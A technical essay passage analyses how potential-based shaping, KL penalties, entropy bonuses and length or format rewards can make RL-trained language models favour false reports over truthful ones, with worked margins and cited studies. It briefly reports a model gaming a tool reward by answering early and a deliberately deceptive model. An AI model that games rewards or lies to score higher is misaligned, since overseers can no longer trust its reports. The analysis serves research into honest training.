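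### Final states

If the designer forgets to reset the potential to zero at the end, and the finished response keeps a potential of c times its length, the added rewards sum to exactly the plain length bonus. Potential-based shaping therefore guarantees the same ranking only if every finished response has the same final potential.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first yields 1,000γ and entering the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

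Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but found that this fails because the states just before the end can have equally misleading potentials. In the length example, it would remove the final deduction that offsets the earlier shaping rewards, leaving the two responses with 0.099 and 0.149. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops solves the problem. A state where one episode stops can still have a non-zero potential in other episodes that pass through it.

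The accumulated shaping bonus must also be subtracted when a time limit ends the episode. Training runs usually cut off responses that reach a maximum length. If the code subtracts the bonus only when the model ends its own response, a response that reaches a 2,000-token limit keeps a bonus of about 2, which is 50 times the 0.04 margin.

### Reports made in a single step

If the whole response is a single report, there are no intermediate states. The policy moves directly from the prompt to a final state with a potential of zero, so the added reward is

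γ × 0 − Φ(prompt) = −Φ(prompt).

The total shaping reward can differ between prompts but not between reports to the same prompt. A bonus for saying "yes", stating high confidence or using a particular format therefore can't be potential-based in this setting. Writing any of these bonuses as a potential would require giving different final states different values, which the zero-potential condition forbids.

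*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) uses a one-step example to show that a bonus for an action can make a worse action optimal. In the example, a controller can submit its work and earn 1, or check it first, which leads to a bad result and earns 0. A bonus of more than 1 for checking makes checking optimal.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, note that some researchers have extended the guarantee to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. This doesn't make a bonus for a report safe, because in the one-step case such a potential adds −Φ(prompt, report), which depends on the report. To recover the original preference, the policy would have to add Φ back when choosing its report, and ordinary training does not do this.

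Longer responses have intermediate states, but the shaping rewards still add up to −Φ(prompt), so they have no effect on a training algorithm that uses only each response's total reward. GRPO, for example, scores each response relative to the others sampled for the same prompt, so a constant added to all of their rewards cancels. Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual tokens or steps.

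A constant bonus per prompt is also safe only if the policy can't influence which prompt comes next. In a conversation, the model's first report may affect the second question. If some second questions carry a larger bonus, training rewards the model for steering toward them. A potential-based term would treat the whole conversation as one episode and subtract that advantage when the model gains it.

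### KL penalties and negative margins

Potential-based shaping remains harmless when training includes a KL penalty. Yi and Song proved that it subtracts the same constant, the average potential of the starting states, from every policy's expected total reward. Shaping does not change the KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and the reference policy. The policy with the highest penalised total is therefore the same with or without shaping, including the exact probability it gives each report.

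Multiplying the payment by a positive number, which Ng and colleagues also list as harmless, does not have this property. Doubling the payment with the penalty's coefficient fixed has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the coefficient.

Because potential-based shaping leaves every margin unchanged, it can't make a negative margin positive. For the agent with a quality score of 0.11 in the example from Frongillo and colleagues, honestly reporting "high" earns 0.48 and lying earns 0.52, a margin of −0.04 under any choice of potentials. A bonus of 0.05 for reporting "high" would make the honest report earn more in this case, but it would also reverse the preference of any agent whose margin for truthfully reporting "low" is below 0.05.

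### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes that the potentials stay fixed, but designers often want to learn them while the agent is training. Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping still preserves the optimal policies if each potential in the formula is the one that applied when the agent visited the state. The added reward for a move is then

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

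where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived at the two states. Each value again appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum still reduces to a starting value that does not depend on the agent's actions. The potential need not settle down. Devlin and Kudenko illustrated this with agents whose potentials kept changing at random.

The cancellation fails if a state's potential changes between the agent's arrival and its departure. Suppose a partial response has a potential of 0.05 when the policy reaches it, and an update lowers that potential to 0.03 before the program calculates the next reward. Without discounting, a shaping reward of 0.02 remains, which is half the margin in the two-agent example.

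### Why the learning path can still differ

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can change how an agent learns it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) made this precise for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with every Q-value raised by the potential of its state.

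Given the same experience, the two learners make identical updates. The first receives the next state's potential as part of its reward, while the second already includes it in its estimate of the next state's value. Their Q-values therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in the state. Most learning agents choose actions by the differences between Q-values, so the two learners also behave identically.

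Shaping thus works like changing the initial values, which can help or hurt learning. Wiewiora warns that if the initial values are too low, the number of steps needed to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In deterministic environments, starting with optimistic values avoids this. According to Klassen, a good potential is an estimate of the best total reward available from each state. If the estimate were perfect, the optimal value of every state after shaping would be zero, which would make learning easy.

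For a one-step report, shaping shifts the starting values of "yes" and "no" by the same amount, so the learning path doesn't change either. In longer responses, partial texts can have different potentials, which may lead the learner to try some continuations more often early in training. This can affect the final policy if training stops early, which is a real possibility when the margin is small.

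Language-model developers use policy-gradient methods more often than Q-learning. If such a method credits each token with all the reward that follows it, shaping without discounting lowers that credit by the potential of the current state. The reduction is the same whichever token the policy chooses, so it changes the noise in the update but not the average. A potential close to the expected unshaped reward can reduce the noise, which is useful when each response gets a reward of 1 or 0 and the margin is 0.04.

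Other methods credit each token with only the next few rewards, plus an estimate of the rest. Until that estimate is accurate, tokens early in a response get the length increments without the full deduction that offsets them, so the policy may temporarily learn to write longer responses.

When several agents learn at once, the path can also determine which equilibrium they reach. Grześ summarises proofs that potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria. In peer prediction, that set includes truthful reporting and uninformative equilibria in which every agent always gives the same answer. Devlin and Kudenko point out that shaping can change how agents explore, and so which joint behaviour they settle on. Shaping could therefore lead a group to an uninformative equilibrium instead of the truthful one.

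### Potential-based shaping in work from 2026

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate how much of a response remains. With n tokens left, its target is −(1 − γ^n), which is near −1 when much remains and reaches 0 at the end. If γ is 0.99, the target is about −0.63 with 100 tokens left and −0.10 with 10 left.

They describe two ways to use this estimate in reinforcement learning. Adding the underlying length reward to the task reward changes the objective, because it favours shorter responses. Using the estimate as a potential, set to zero at the end of the response, rewards tokens that bring the response closer to finishing but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. They did no reinforcement learning with the estimate, so they have not tested whether this speeds up training.

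Zhang and colleagues add that the guarantee assumes a fixed potential. Their estimate depends on the policy that produced the training responses, so it becomes less accurate as the policy changes. But if developers update the estimate during training, the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly". Zhang and colleagues recommend training the length model first, then freezing it.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) are less cautious in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They keep updating the potential throughout training and cite the 2012 proof to argue that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In their method, a small vision-language model judges which of two images is closer to the goal, and a second model learns a potential from these judgements. They tested the method on robot-control tasks.

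The two positions can be reconciled because Müller and Kudenko recalculate all stored shaping rewards whenever the potential changes, so each episode uses a single version and the intermediate terms cancel. Without this step, two responses to the same prompt could have different starting potentials because the program scored them at different times. An algorithm that compared those responses would measure a difference in reward unrelated to their quality.

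Müller and Kudenko argue that errors by the vision-language model only reduce the speed-up, whereas using its judgements directly as a reward could teach the wrong behaviour. They also keep the potential below 0.9 so that the last step still has a positive reward, since reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. In the two-agent example, the expected payment is 0.52, so if the potential before the last token were 0.6, finishing an honest response would give an average reward of −0.08 at that step. Early in training, this could discourage the policy from finishing.

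*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference in potential to train a model that answers questions about images and can run code to crop or enlarge them. The training program collects one answer before the model uses the tool and another afterwards. Each answer scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and the tool call earns the second score minus the first. Feng and colleagues treat the score as a potential and cite the 1999 theorem. They call this a soundness argument, not a guarantee for the full method, because the program normalises the differences within each group of responses and the score only approximates the value of a state.

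Another reason is that the method uses only part of a potential-based term. The full term would also reward any improvement before the tool call and subtract the final score at the end. Without those parts, a response that is wrong before the tool call and right afterwards earns 2, while one that is right both times earns 0, even though both end with the correct answer. The program also turns this reward off when the tool makes the answer worse, much as Randløv and Alstrøm did not penalise riding away from the goal. A separate accuracy reward still penalises those tool calls.

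These departures had little visible effect on accuracy. As Feng and colleagues raised the weight of the tool reward from 0.05 to 0.5, average accuracy across 12 benchmarks stayed between 67.7% and 68.1%. In a version that added the two scores, they saw the model cheat by writing its answer early, which could raise both scores. Subtracting the first score prevented this because the two gains cancel.

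Yi and Song prove the theorem for a controller that chooses a language-model agent's next action, such as retrieving information, checking its work or submitting an answer. Their experiments do not test shaping, because they set every potential to zero and reward only the final result. They do show that a controller can learn to have the agent check its work without a bonus for checking. On coding tasks, the share of runs with a check before submission rose from 0 to 17.8%, and accuracy rose by 10 percentage points. Forcing a check before every submission left coding accuracy unchanged.

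## KL penalties and entropy bonuses

Unlike potential-based shaping, a KL penalty changes which policy is best. It penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, so if the reference policy usually lies, the best policy under the penalty may also usually lie. A KL penalty alone can't make lying more common than it was in the reference policy, but an entropy bonus can, because it rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses.

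### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let R(y) be the expected payment for report y, π(y) the policy's probability of giving that report, and π₀(y) the reference policy's probability. With a KL penalty, training maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The second sum is the KL divergence, and β is the price per unit of divergence.

Suppose the reference policy in the two-agent example lies 80% of the time and β is 0.05. A policy identical to the reference earns 0.488 on average and has no penalty. A policy that always tells the truth earns 0.52, but its divergence from the reference is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. The penalty is therefore 0.080, which leaves 0.440. Complete honesty scores lower than no training, and the best policy tells the truth more often than the reference but not always.

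The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows where. The probabilities must add up to 1, so it adds λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

R(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every report. The best policy is therefore

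π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β).

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that the objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. Any report the reference policy sometimes gives keeps a probability above zero.

Dividing the truth's probability by the lie's removes the constant. The odds of truth over the lie are the reference odds times exp(margin/β), so the lie keeps the higher probability when

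β × ln[π₀(lie)/π₀(truth)] > margin.

A reference policy that lies 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the lie. With a margin of 0.04, the threshold is β = 0.04/ln 4, or about 0.029. The best policy tells the truth 36% of the time at β = 0.05 and 65% of the time at β = 0.02.

The threshold depends on both the reference policy and the payment. The table gives it for the matching payment and the log payment at 60% accuracy:

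| Reference policy lies | Threshold β, margin 0.04 | Threshold β, margin 0.0032 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.099 | 0.0079 |
| 80% | 0.029 | 0.0023 |
| 90% | 0.018 | 0.0015 |
| 99% | 0.0087 | 0.0007 |

The threshold falls fairly slowly as the reference policy becomes more dishonest, because it depends on the logarithm of that policy's odds of lying. It falls in proportion to the margin. With a margin of 0.9, as for a correctness check in Mistral's scheme, the threshold for a reference policy that lies 80% of the time would be 0.65.

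*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the formula in a simulation with two good responses. One had a reward of 0.75 and the other a reward of 1, but the reference policy gave the first about 6.7 times the probability of the second. The formula predicts that the higher-reward response becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below 0.132. In the simulation, it was less likely at β = 0.15 and more likely at β = 0.10.

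They also point out that when β is small, small differences in reward change the optimum sharply. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10^43, and the margin of 0.04 multiplies them by about 10^17. A reference policy's odds could outweigh that only if it almost never told the truth.

GX-Chen and colleagues see this concentration as a problem because developers often want varied answers. It helps truthful reporting as long as the total reward favours the truth. If another term added to the reward gives the lie an advantage of 0.04, the policy concentrates on the lie under the same formula.

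### Ranking and direction under the penalty

Because exp(margin/β) is greater than 1 for any positive margin, the odds of truth always rise relative to the reference policy. In the example, the truthful share rises from 20% to 20.6% at β = 1, to 36% at β = 0.05, and to 65% at β = 0.02. A KL penalty alone can therefore leave a false report ranked above the truth, but it never lowers the odds of truth. If the reference policy already ranks the truth first, the best policy does too.

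With more than two possible reports, the report with the highest reward still always gains probability. A false report can also gain probability if it earns a higher reward than most of the others, but it becomes less likely relative to the true report.

If the margin is zero, the penalty keeps the odds the same as in the reference policy for any β, so lowering β doesn't help. This might happen when an expert model already has the answer and its predictions don't depend on the agent's report.

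GX-Chen and colleagues tested training with equal rewards on a 3-billion-parameter language model. The model received a reward of 1 for answering "1" or "2" in the right format and 0 otherwise. In all but one of the ordinary runs, across several values of β, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually "1", which was more likely in the original model. The optimum would have kept the original ratio, so the complete loss of the other answer must have come partly from the training process. A policy with a margin near zero may therefore end up always lying or always telling the truth for reasons unrelated to the mechanism.

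### Many wordings of the same report

A language model can word the same report in many ways, but the mechanism's payment depends only on the report. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL divergence for two groups of responses into a part that compares the groups' total probabilities and parts that compare the responses within each group. If all wordings of a report earn the same payment, the best policy keeps their relative probabilities as they were in the reference policy, so the parts within each group add nothing to the KL penalty. The threshold then depends on the reference policy's total probability of lying, summed over all wordings.

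A policy's most likely response can be truthful even when the policy usually lies. Suppose the reference policy states the truth in one fixed wording 20% of the time and lies in 40 different wordings, each 2% of the time. The truthful response is ten times as likely as any single lie, yet the policy lies 80% of the time. After training with β = 0.05, the truthful response has a probability of 36% and each lie has 1.6%, so the policy still lies nearly two thirds of the time.

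### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds α times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(y) ln π(y), to the payment. Developers use it to keep a policy from settling on one response too early. According to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, subtracting the KL divergence is the same as adding the entropy and the average log probability of the responses under the reference policy. That average is constant when the reference policy gives every response the same probability, so an entropy bonus works like a KL penalty toward such a policy.

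The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(R(y)/α). The order of single responses always follows their payments, however large the bonus is. But if the truth has n(truth) wordings and the lie has n(lie), the policy lies more often than it tells the truth when

α × ln[n(lie)/n(truth)] > margin.

If the lie has four times as many wordings, the threshold is again about 0.029, because a policy that chose wordings at random would lie 80% of the time. At α = 0.05, the best policy tells the truth 36% of the time, regardless of where training started. A policy that started 90% truthful would therefore move toward lying, which a KL penalty alone could not cause.

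The number of possible wordings grows exponentially with length, so the condition is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose a false report can run 50 tokens longer than the truthful one because the policy can invent supporting details, and each extra token offers a choice of two words. The false report then has 2^50 times as many wordings, and the entropy bonus favors it by 50 × α × ln 2. An α of about 0.0012 is enough to offset the margin of 0.04. The entropy bonus here acts like a length bonus of 0.69α per token. Averaging the entropy over tokens instead of summing it would not reward extra length in this way.

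Some training objectives contain both terms. If all the wordings of a report are equally likely under the reference policy, the lie has the larger total when

β × ln[π₀(lie)/π₀(truth)] + α × ln[n(lie)/n(truth)] > margin,

where π₀ now refers to all the wordings of a report together. Suppose the reference policy lies 60% of the time, β is 0.05, the lie has three times as many wordings and α is 0.02. The KL penalty contributes 0.020 and the entropy bonus 0.022. Each is smaller than the 0.04 margin, but together they exceed it, so a developer who tests the two terms separately would miss the problem.

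### Rankings in preference-trained models

In 2024, Chen and colleagues derived the same formula for preference training, in which the data record which of two responses people prefer. It covers both DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a reward model to the preferences and then trains the policy on it with a KL penalty. If a share a of raters prefers one response, perfect training multiplies the reference odds in its favour by

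[a/(1 − a)]^(1/β).

The log of a/(1 − a) replaces the margin. When raters split 51% to 49%, it is 0.04, the same as the margin in the two-agent example.

The models they tested were far from this optimum. Most correctly ranked fewer than 60% of the pairs in common preference datasets. On one validation set, the models' accuracy fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the median accuracy that perfect training would have achieved. The penalty explains a smaller part of the errors. Perfect training would have given Gemma-7B-IT, for example, an accuracy between 67% and 100%, depending on β.

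To see why, Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO and tracked individual preference pairs. In the run they describe in most detail, on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the held-out loss was lowest. The loss had fallen mostly because training had widened the gap between the two responses in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

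They also proved how far the loss on a pair must fall before its ranking is right. If c is the log of the reference odds in favour of the worse response, the loss must fall to

ln(1 + exp(−βc)).

The DPO loss for every pair starts at ln 2, or about 0.69. If the reference model favors the rejected response by odds of 4 to 1 and β = 0.1, the loss only has to fall below about 0.63 for the trained model to favor the preferred response. If c, the log of those odds, is 50, the loss has to fall below about 0.007. Values of c that large are possible for long responses because log probabilities add up over tokens.

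In one set of experiments, ranking accuracy and the share of responses that a judge preferred rose together while the model was still close to the reference model, but later moved in opposite directions. *AMaPO* (2025) still uses ranking accuracy as its main measure of training, though it notes that the measure predicts performance only within a certain range of KL divergence. Ranking accuracy also compares two particular texts, so it doesn't show how often a model lies across all wordings.

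In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that favour the better response more than the reference policy does but still rank it below the worse one. They prove that DPO's gradient weakens as a policy moves through this space, so training can stall there. In the two-agent example, the space consists of the policies that tell the truth between 20% and 50% of the time, including the best policy at β = 0.05.

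When the best policy under the KL penalty ranks a pair wrongly, whether DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives depends on the data, though Yang and colleagues also argue that they always do. If the data contain the true proportion of raters who prefer each response, Chen and colleagues' formula gives both methods the same optimum, even when it ranks the worse response first. If each pair has only one verdict, DPO can keep lowering its loss by raising the preferred response's probability relative to the other's without limit, so no finite β keeps the lie ranked first at the optimum.

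This may help explain why the deceptive model that Qiu and colleagues trained recovered most of its truthfulness. However, DPO normally uses the starting model as the reference, and in that case the starting model would have been the deceptive one.

Yang and colleagues propose adding a reward for the gap between the two responses' log probabilities. On Arena-Hard, a test of responses to difficult user requests, their method raised the win rate of a Llama model to 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The win rate doesn't measure how many rankings the method corrected.

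*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) directly measured how models order responses. All the methods it compared train on ranked lists instead of single pairs, and all of them brought the models' orderings closer to the target than before training. So preference training can improve rankings, although an ordering can correlate better with the target and still contain many wrong pairs.

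### Estimators that change the penalty

All these results assume that the training program applies the KL penalty as written. It can't calculate the divergence exactly, because that would require adding up over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from the responses it samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators. For each sampled token, let r be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. The estimators are

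K1 = −ln r and K3 = r − 1 − ln r.

The K1 and K3 estimators both give the correct KL divergence on average, and K3 is less noisy. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, and a correct average value doesn't guarantee a correct gradient.

The gradient of the divergence has two parts. A change in the policy alters the estimate for a given response, and it also alters which responses the policy gives. If the program adds the estimate to the loss, it takes account of only the first part. If it subtracts the estimate from the reward, it takes account of only the second. For K1, the first part averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the right gradient. The other combinations do not, as long as the program uses only one of the two places:

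| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The stated penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero, so no penalty | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | A forward KL penalty on each token | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | A different, strongly biased penalty | Partial or complete collapse |

Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. Putting K3 in the reward failed at every value of β. Putting K1 in the reward gave better final models than putting K3 in the loss. For the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain.

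Standard versions of GRPO put K3 in the loss, so the usual threshold doesn't apply to them. A forward KL penalty averages the log ratio over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. For a report of one token, the lie stays ahead when

2β × [π₀(lie) − π₀(truth)] > margin.

If the reference policy lies 80% of the time, the threshold is 0.033, close to the 0.029 for the ordinary penalty. If it lies 99% of the time, the threshold is 0.020, compared with 0.0087 for the ordinary penalty. The difference in brackets can't exceed 1, so any β below half the margin makes the truth more likely than the lie, however often the reference policy lies, as long as it sometimes tells the truth.

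Lying is harder to eliminate completely under the forward penalty than under the ordinary one. With β = 0.001 and a reference policy that lies 80% of the time, the best policy still lies about 2% of the time under the forward penalty, but practically never under the ordinary penalty.

Including K3 in the reward can even reverse the direction of training. It more heavily penalizes a response that has become much rarer than it was in the reference policy, which makes that response rarer still. Suppose β is 0.05 and random variation in training has reduced the truthful share from 20% to 5%. The penalty is then about 0.081 for a truthful report and about 0.001 for a lie. The difference is twice the 0.04 margin in favor of the truth, so further training makes truthful reports even less likely.

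Shah and colleagues also studied asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from responses produced by an older version of itself. None of the four combinations gives the right gradient here, but two of them, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, still stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty. At β = 0.005, the penalty can therefore be useful for reasons that have little to do with its optimum.

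### Coefficients in current training

The coefficients that developers use fall on both sides of the thresholds. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of a course on language-model training that Open-instruct, an open-source training library, uses 0.05. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical interfaces, compared a coefficient of 0.005 against no penalty for its 7-billion-parameter models.

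Suppose again that the reference policy lies 80% of the time, and that the program applies the stated penalty without rescaling the payments. The best policy then tells the truth this often:

| β | Matching payment, margin 0.04 | Log payment, margin 0.0032 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 21% |
| 0.005 | 99.9% | 32% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% | 86% |

At β = 0.005, the choice of payment alone decides whether the best policy mostly lies or almost always tells the truth.

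Many developers have dropped the KL penalty. Besides Mistral's Magistral, Lambert lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Kimi's training methods from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a method for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to 0.

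Lambert says that developers now worry more about the gap between the policy they are updating and the version that produced the training responses. Newer methods limit that gap instead of the distance from a fixed reference policy, so many small updates in the same direction can still move the policy far from its starting point.

Without a penalty, the starting policy does not affect which policy is best, only how long training takes to reach it. Lambert also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that even without an explicit penalty, reinforcement learning tends to reach the policies closest to the original model among those that solve a new task.

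An early method for language models changed β during training. Developers chose a target for the KL divergence, and the program raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below it, by at most 2% per update. Starting from 0.02, β could pass the threshold of 0.029 after 19 updates, and a developer who checked only the initial value would not notice.

If the program holds the divergence at its target, the margin no longer determines how truthful the policy can become. Moving from 20% truthful to 50% takes a divergence of at least 0.22, whether the margin is 0.04 or 0.0032. Moving from 1% to 50% takes at least 1.61. Any change in the wording of the reports also counts toward the target, which leaves less divergence for making them truthful.

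### Honest and dishonest reference policies

The main argument for a KL penalty is that it protects good behaviour the model already has. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* illustrates this with a model that has learned to carry a grandmother out of a burning building. If the model stays close to its earlier behaviour, it is unlikely to blow up the building to get her out faster, even if that would earn a high reward. The post adds that a minimal change in behaviour is not quite what people want.

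For truthful reports, the protection matters when another added term has given the lie the higher total. With the length bonus of 0.001 per token, for example, a false response of 150 tokens comes out 0.01 ahead of a truthful one of 100 tokens. The next table gives the truthful share of the best policy with and without this length bonus:

| Reference policy | Total reward favours | Truthful share, β = 0.05 | Truthful share, β = 0.005 |
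|---|---|---|---|
| 80% truthful | Lie, by 0.01 | 77% | 35% |
| 80% truthful | Truth, by 0.04 | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 20% truthful | Lie, by 0.01 | 17% | 3% |
| 20% truthful | Truth, by 0.04 | 36% | 99.9% |

With the honest reference policy and the length bonus, the larger β slows the shift away from truthful reports but doesn't stop it, and their share falls from 80% to 77%. With the dishonest reference policy and no length bonus, the same β keeps lies more common than truthful reports, even though truthful reports score higher on both the mechanism and the total reward.

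Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the KL penalty passes the reference model's bias on to the trained model, even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In extreme cases, the trained model ignores minority preferences completely. Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem, because training is heading toward a biased policy.

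One method replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which has no reference policy to copy a bias from. It is meant to make the model's answers match the proportions of people's preferences, so that if people split 51% to 49%, the answers do too. For text, the method had to be restricted to responses that resemble natural language. In experiments with two models, it reduced the researchers' measure of mismatch by 29% and 41% compared with the ordinary penalty.

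Matching proportions makes sense for questions of taste but would be a poor goal for truthful reporting. With the margin of 0.04, a policy trained to match proportions would tell the truth 51% of the time and lie 49%. Xiao and colleagues' criticism of the KL penalty therefore applies here, but their alternative does not help.

The forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* compares the formula for the best policy to Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. On this reading, a reward margin of 0.04 is weak evidence unless β is small. A commenter on the post raises a different objection, calling closeness to the original model a hack and preferring to put what developers care about directly into the reward. That would work only if developers could write a reward that favours the truth on every prompt, and the penalty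 is most useful where they have failed.

The experimental evidence for the KL penalty concerns stability more than honesty. In *GUI-Libra*, removing the penalty markedly reduced entropy, which suggests that the policy had settled on a narrow set of actions too early. Scores on recorded tasks also became less predictive of performance on live tasks.

Developers usually apply one β to all prompts, although the reference policy may be honest on some and dishonest on others. Suppose a training set contains only two kinds of prompt. On the first kind, the reference policy is 80% truthful but the length bonus favours the lie. On the second, it is 20% truthful and the total reward favours the truth. Raising β from 0.005 to 0.05 increases the truthful share by about 42 percentage points on the first kind and reduces it by about 64 points on the second. The larger β makes the policy more truthful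 overall only if more than about 61% of the prompts are of the first kind.

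## Length bonuses, length penalties and format rewards

Developers add length and format terms to the reward because models often write too much, ignore the required layout or switch languages. These terms score the text itself, whereas a KL penalty compares the response with the reference policy, so they can make a lie the highest-reward report even if the policy starts out honest. They favour whichever report, true or false, better fits the rewarded length or format, so the same length penalty can favour honesty on one task and lying on another.

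### Length in preference training

Models trained with RLHF tend to write longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on long-form questions, technical questions and conversations. On the long-form questions, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only responses of similar length, 2% of the gain remained on the long-form questions, 27% on the conversations and 53% on the technical questions.

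They also trained models with a reward that depended only on length. On the long-form questions, an automated judge preferred the length-only model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with the usual reward model. The judge may favour long answers, but the length-only model's responses averaged just 118 tokens.

To discourage long responses, Singhal and colleagues added

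σ × (1 − length/N)

to the reward, where N is a maximum length and σ is a running average of the rewards' standard deviation. On two of the three datasets, the reward then failed to rise during training. On the conversations, the average length fell from 94 to 72 tokens, but the judge preferred the new model to the unpenalised one only 44% of the time.

Scaling the length penalty to the standard deviation of the payment would be risky with peer prediction. In the two-agent example, the matching payment is 1 or 0 about equally often, so its standard deviation is 0.5, more than 12 times the 0.04 expected advantage of telling the truth. If the penalty is one standard deviation per 250 tokens, each token lowers the reward by 0.002, and a truthful report more than 20 tokens longer than the lie has a lower expected total reward.

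### Forms of the length term

A fixed penalty per token applies to every response, but other length penalties apply only to some. The penalty in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* is zero up to a set length, then falls linearly to −1 at the maximum length and stays there. If the sloping part is 1,000 tokens wide, each token in it lowers the reward by 0.001, but the penalty doesn't change the difference in reward between two reports that both end before the slope. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty that exempts the first 2,000 tokens of each turn, so a 30-token caveat in a 200-token answer doesn't lower the reward.

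That penalty also applies only to successful attempts. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a simple version, in which a correct answer earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong answer earns 0, where γ is now the penalty per token. Every correct answer earns more than every wrong one as long as γ × length stays below 1. In one test in *ExpThink* (2026), long correct answers earned nothing, just like wrong ones, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to give very short answers that were mostly wrong.

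If the program has an answer key, applying a length penalty only to correct answers keeps truthful reporting more rewarding than lying. If the program checks only whether the report matches the peer's, the truth passes 52% of the time and a lie passes 48%. Suppose the program penalizes only matching reports, and only the truthful report is long enough to incur the penalty. If the penalty is t, the truth earns 0.52 × (1 − t) on average and the lie earns 0.48, so lying earns more once t exceeds 0.077. If the penalty applied to every long response, matching or not, lying would earn more once t exceeded 0.04.

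*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty that compares each correct response with the other correct responses to the same prompt. A response z standard deviations longer than their average earns

1 − α/(1 + e^(−z)),

where α now sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a developer uses this formula for matching reports, and the truthful report is one standard deviation longer than average while the lie is one shorter. The lie then overtakes the truth at an α of about 0.16, and the experiments used values up to 1. Because the formula measures length in standard deviations, even a 30-token caveat can be expensive if the other responses have similar lengths.

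Some terms discourage short responses instead. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) describes a penalty for wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest correct answer in the same group. It acts as a length bonus, but only for wrong answers. The length bonus described under potential-based shaping is later subtracted, so it favours neither long nor short reports.

### Format and language-consistency rewards

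*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a reward for placing the reasoning between two tags. DeepSeek gave it the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. The tags separate the reasoning from the answer, which makes both easier to inspect. Format rewards can also help a model learn its main task. In *DeepDive* (2025), a web-search agent trained without a strict format reward stayed near 8% accuracy, while one trained with that reward scored about 2 percentage points higher throughout training.

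A format reward can, however, discourage truthful replies that the format doesn't allow. Suppose the program accepts only "yes" or "no", but the truthful reply is that the question lacks the information needed to answer it. Giving that reply loses the whole format reward. If that reward is 1, the loss is 25 times the 0.04 margin.

During training, a format reward can also favour lying if the policy formats its lies better than its truthful reports. With a format reward of 1, truthful reporting loses its advantage if lies follow the format 4 percentage points more often than truthful reports do. The effect ends once the policy learns to format both correctly.

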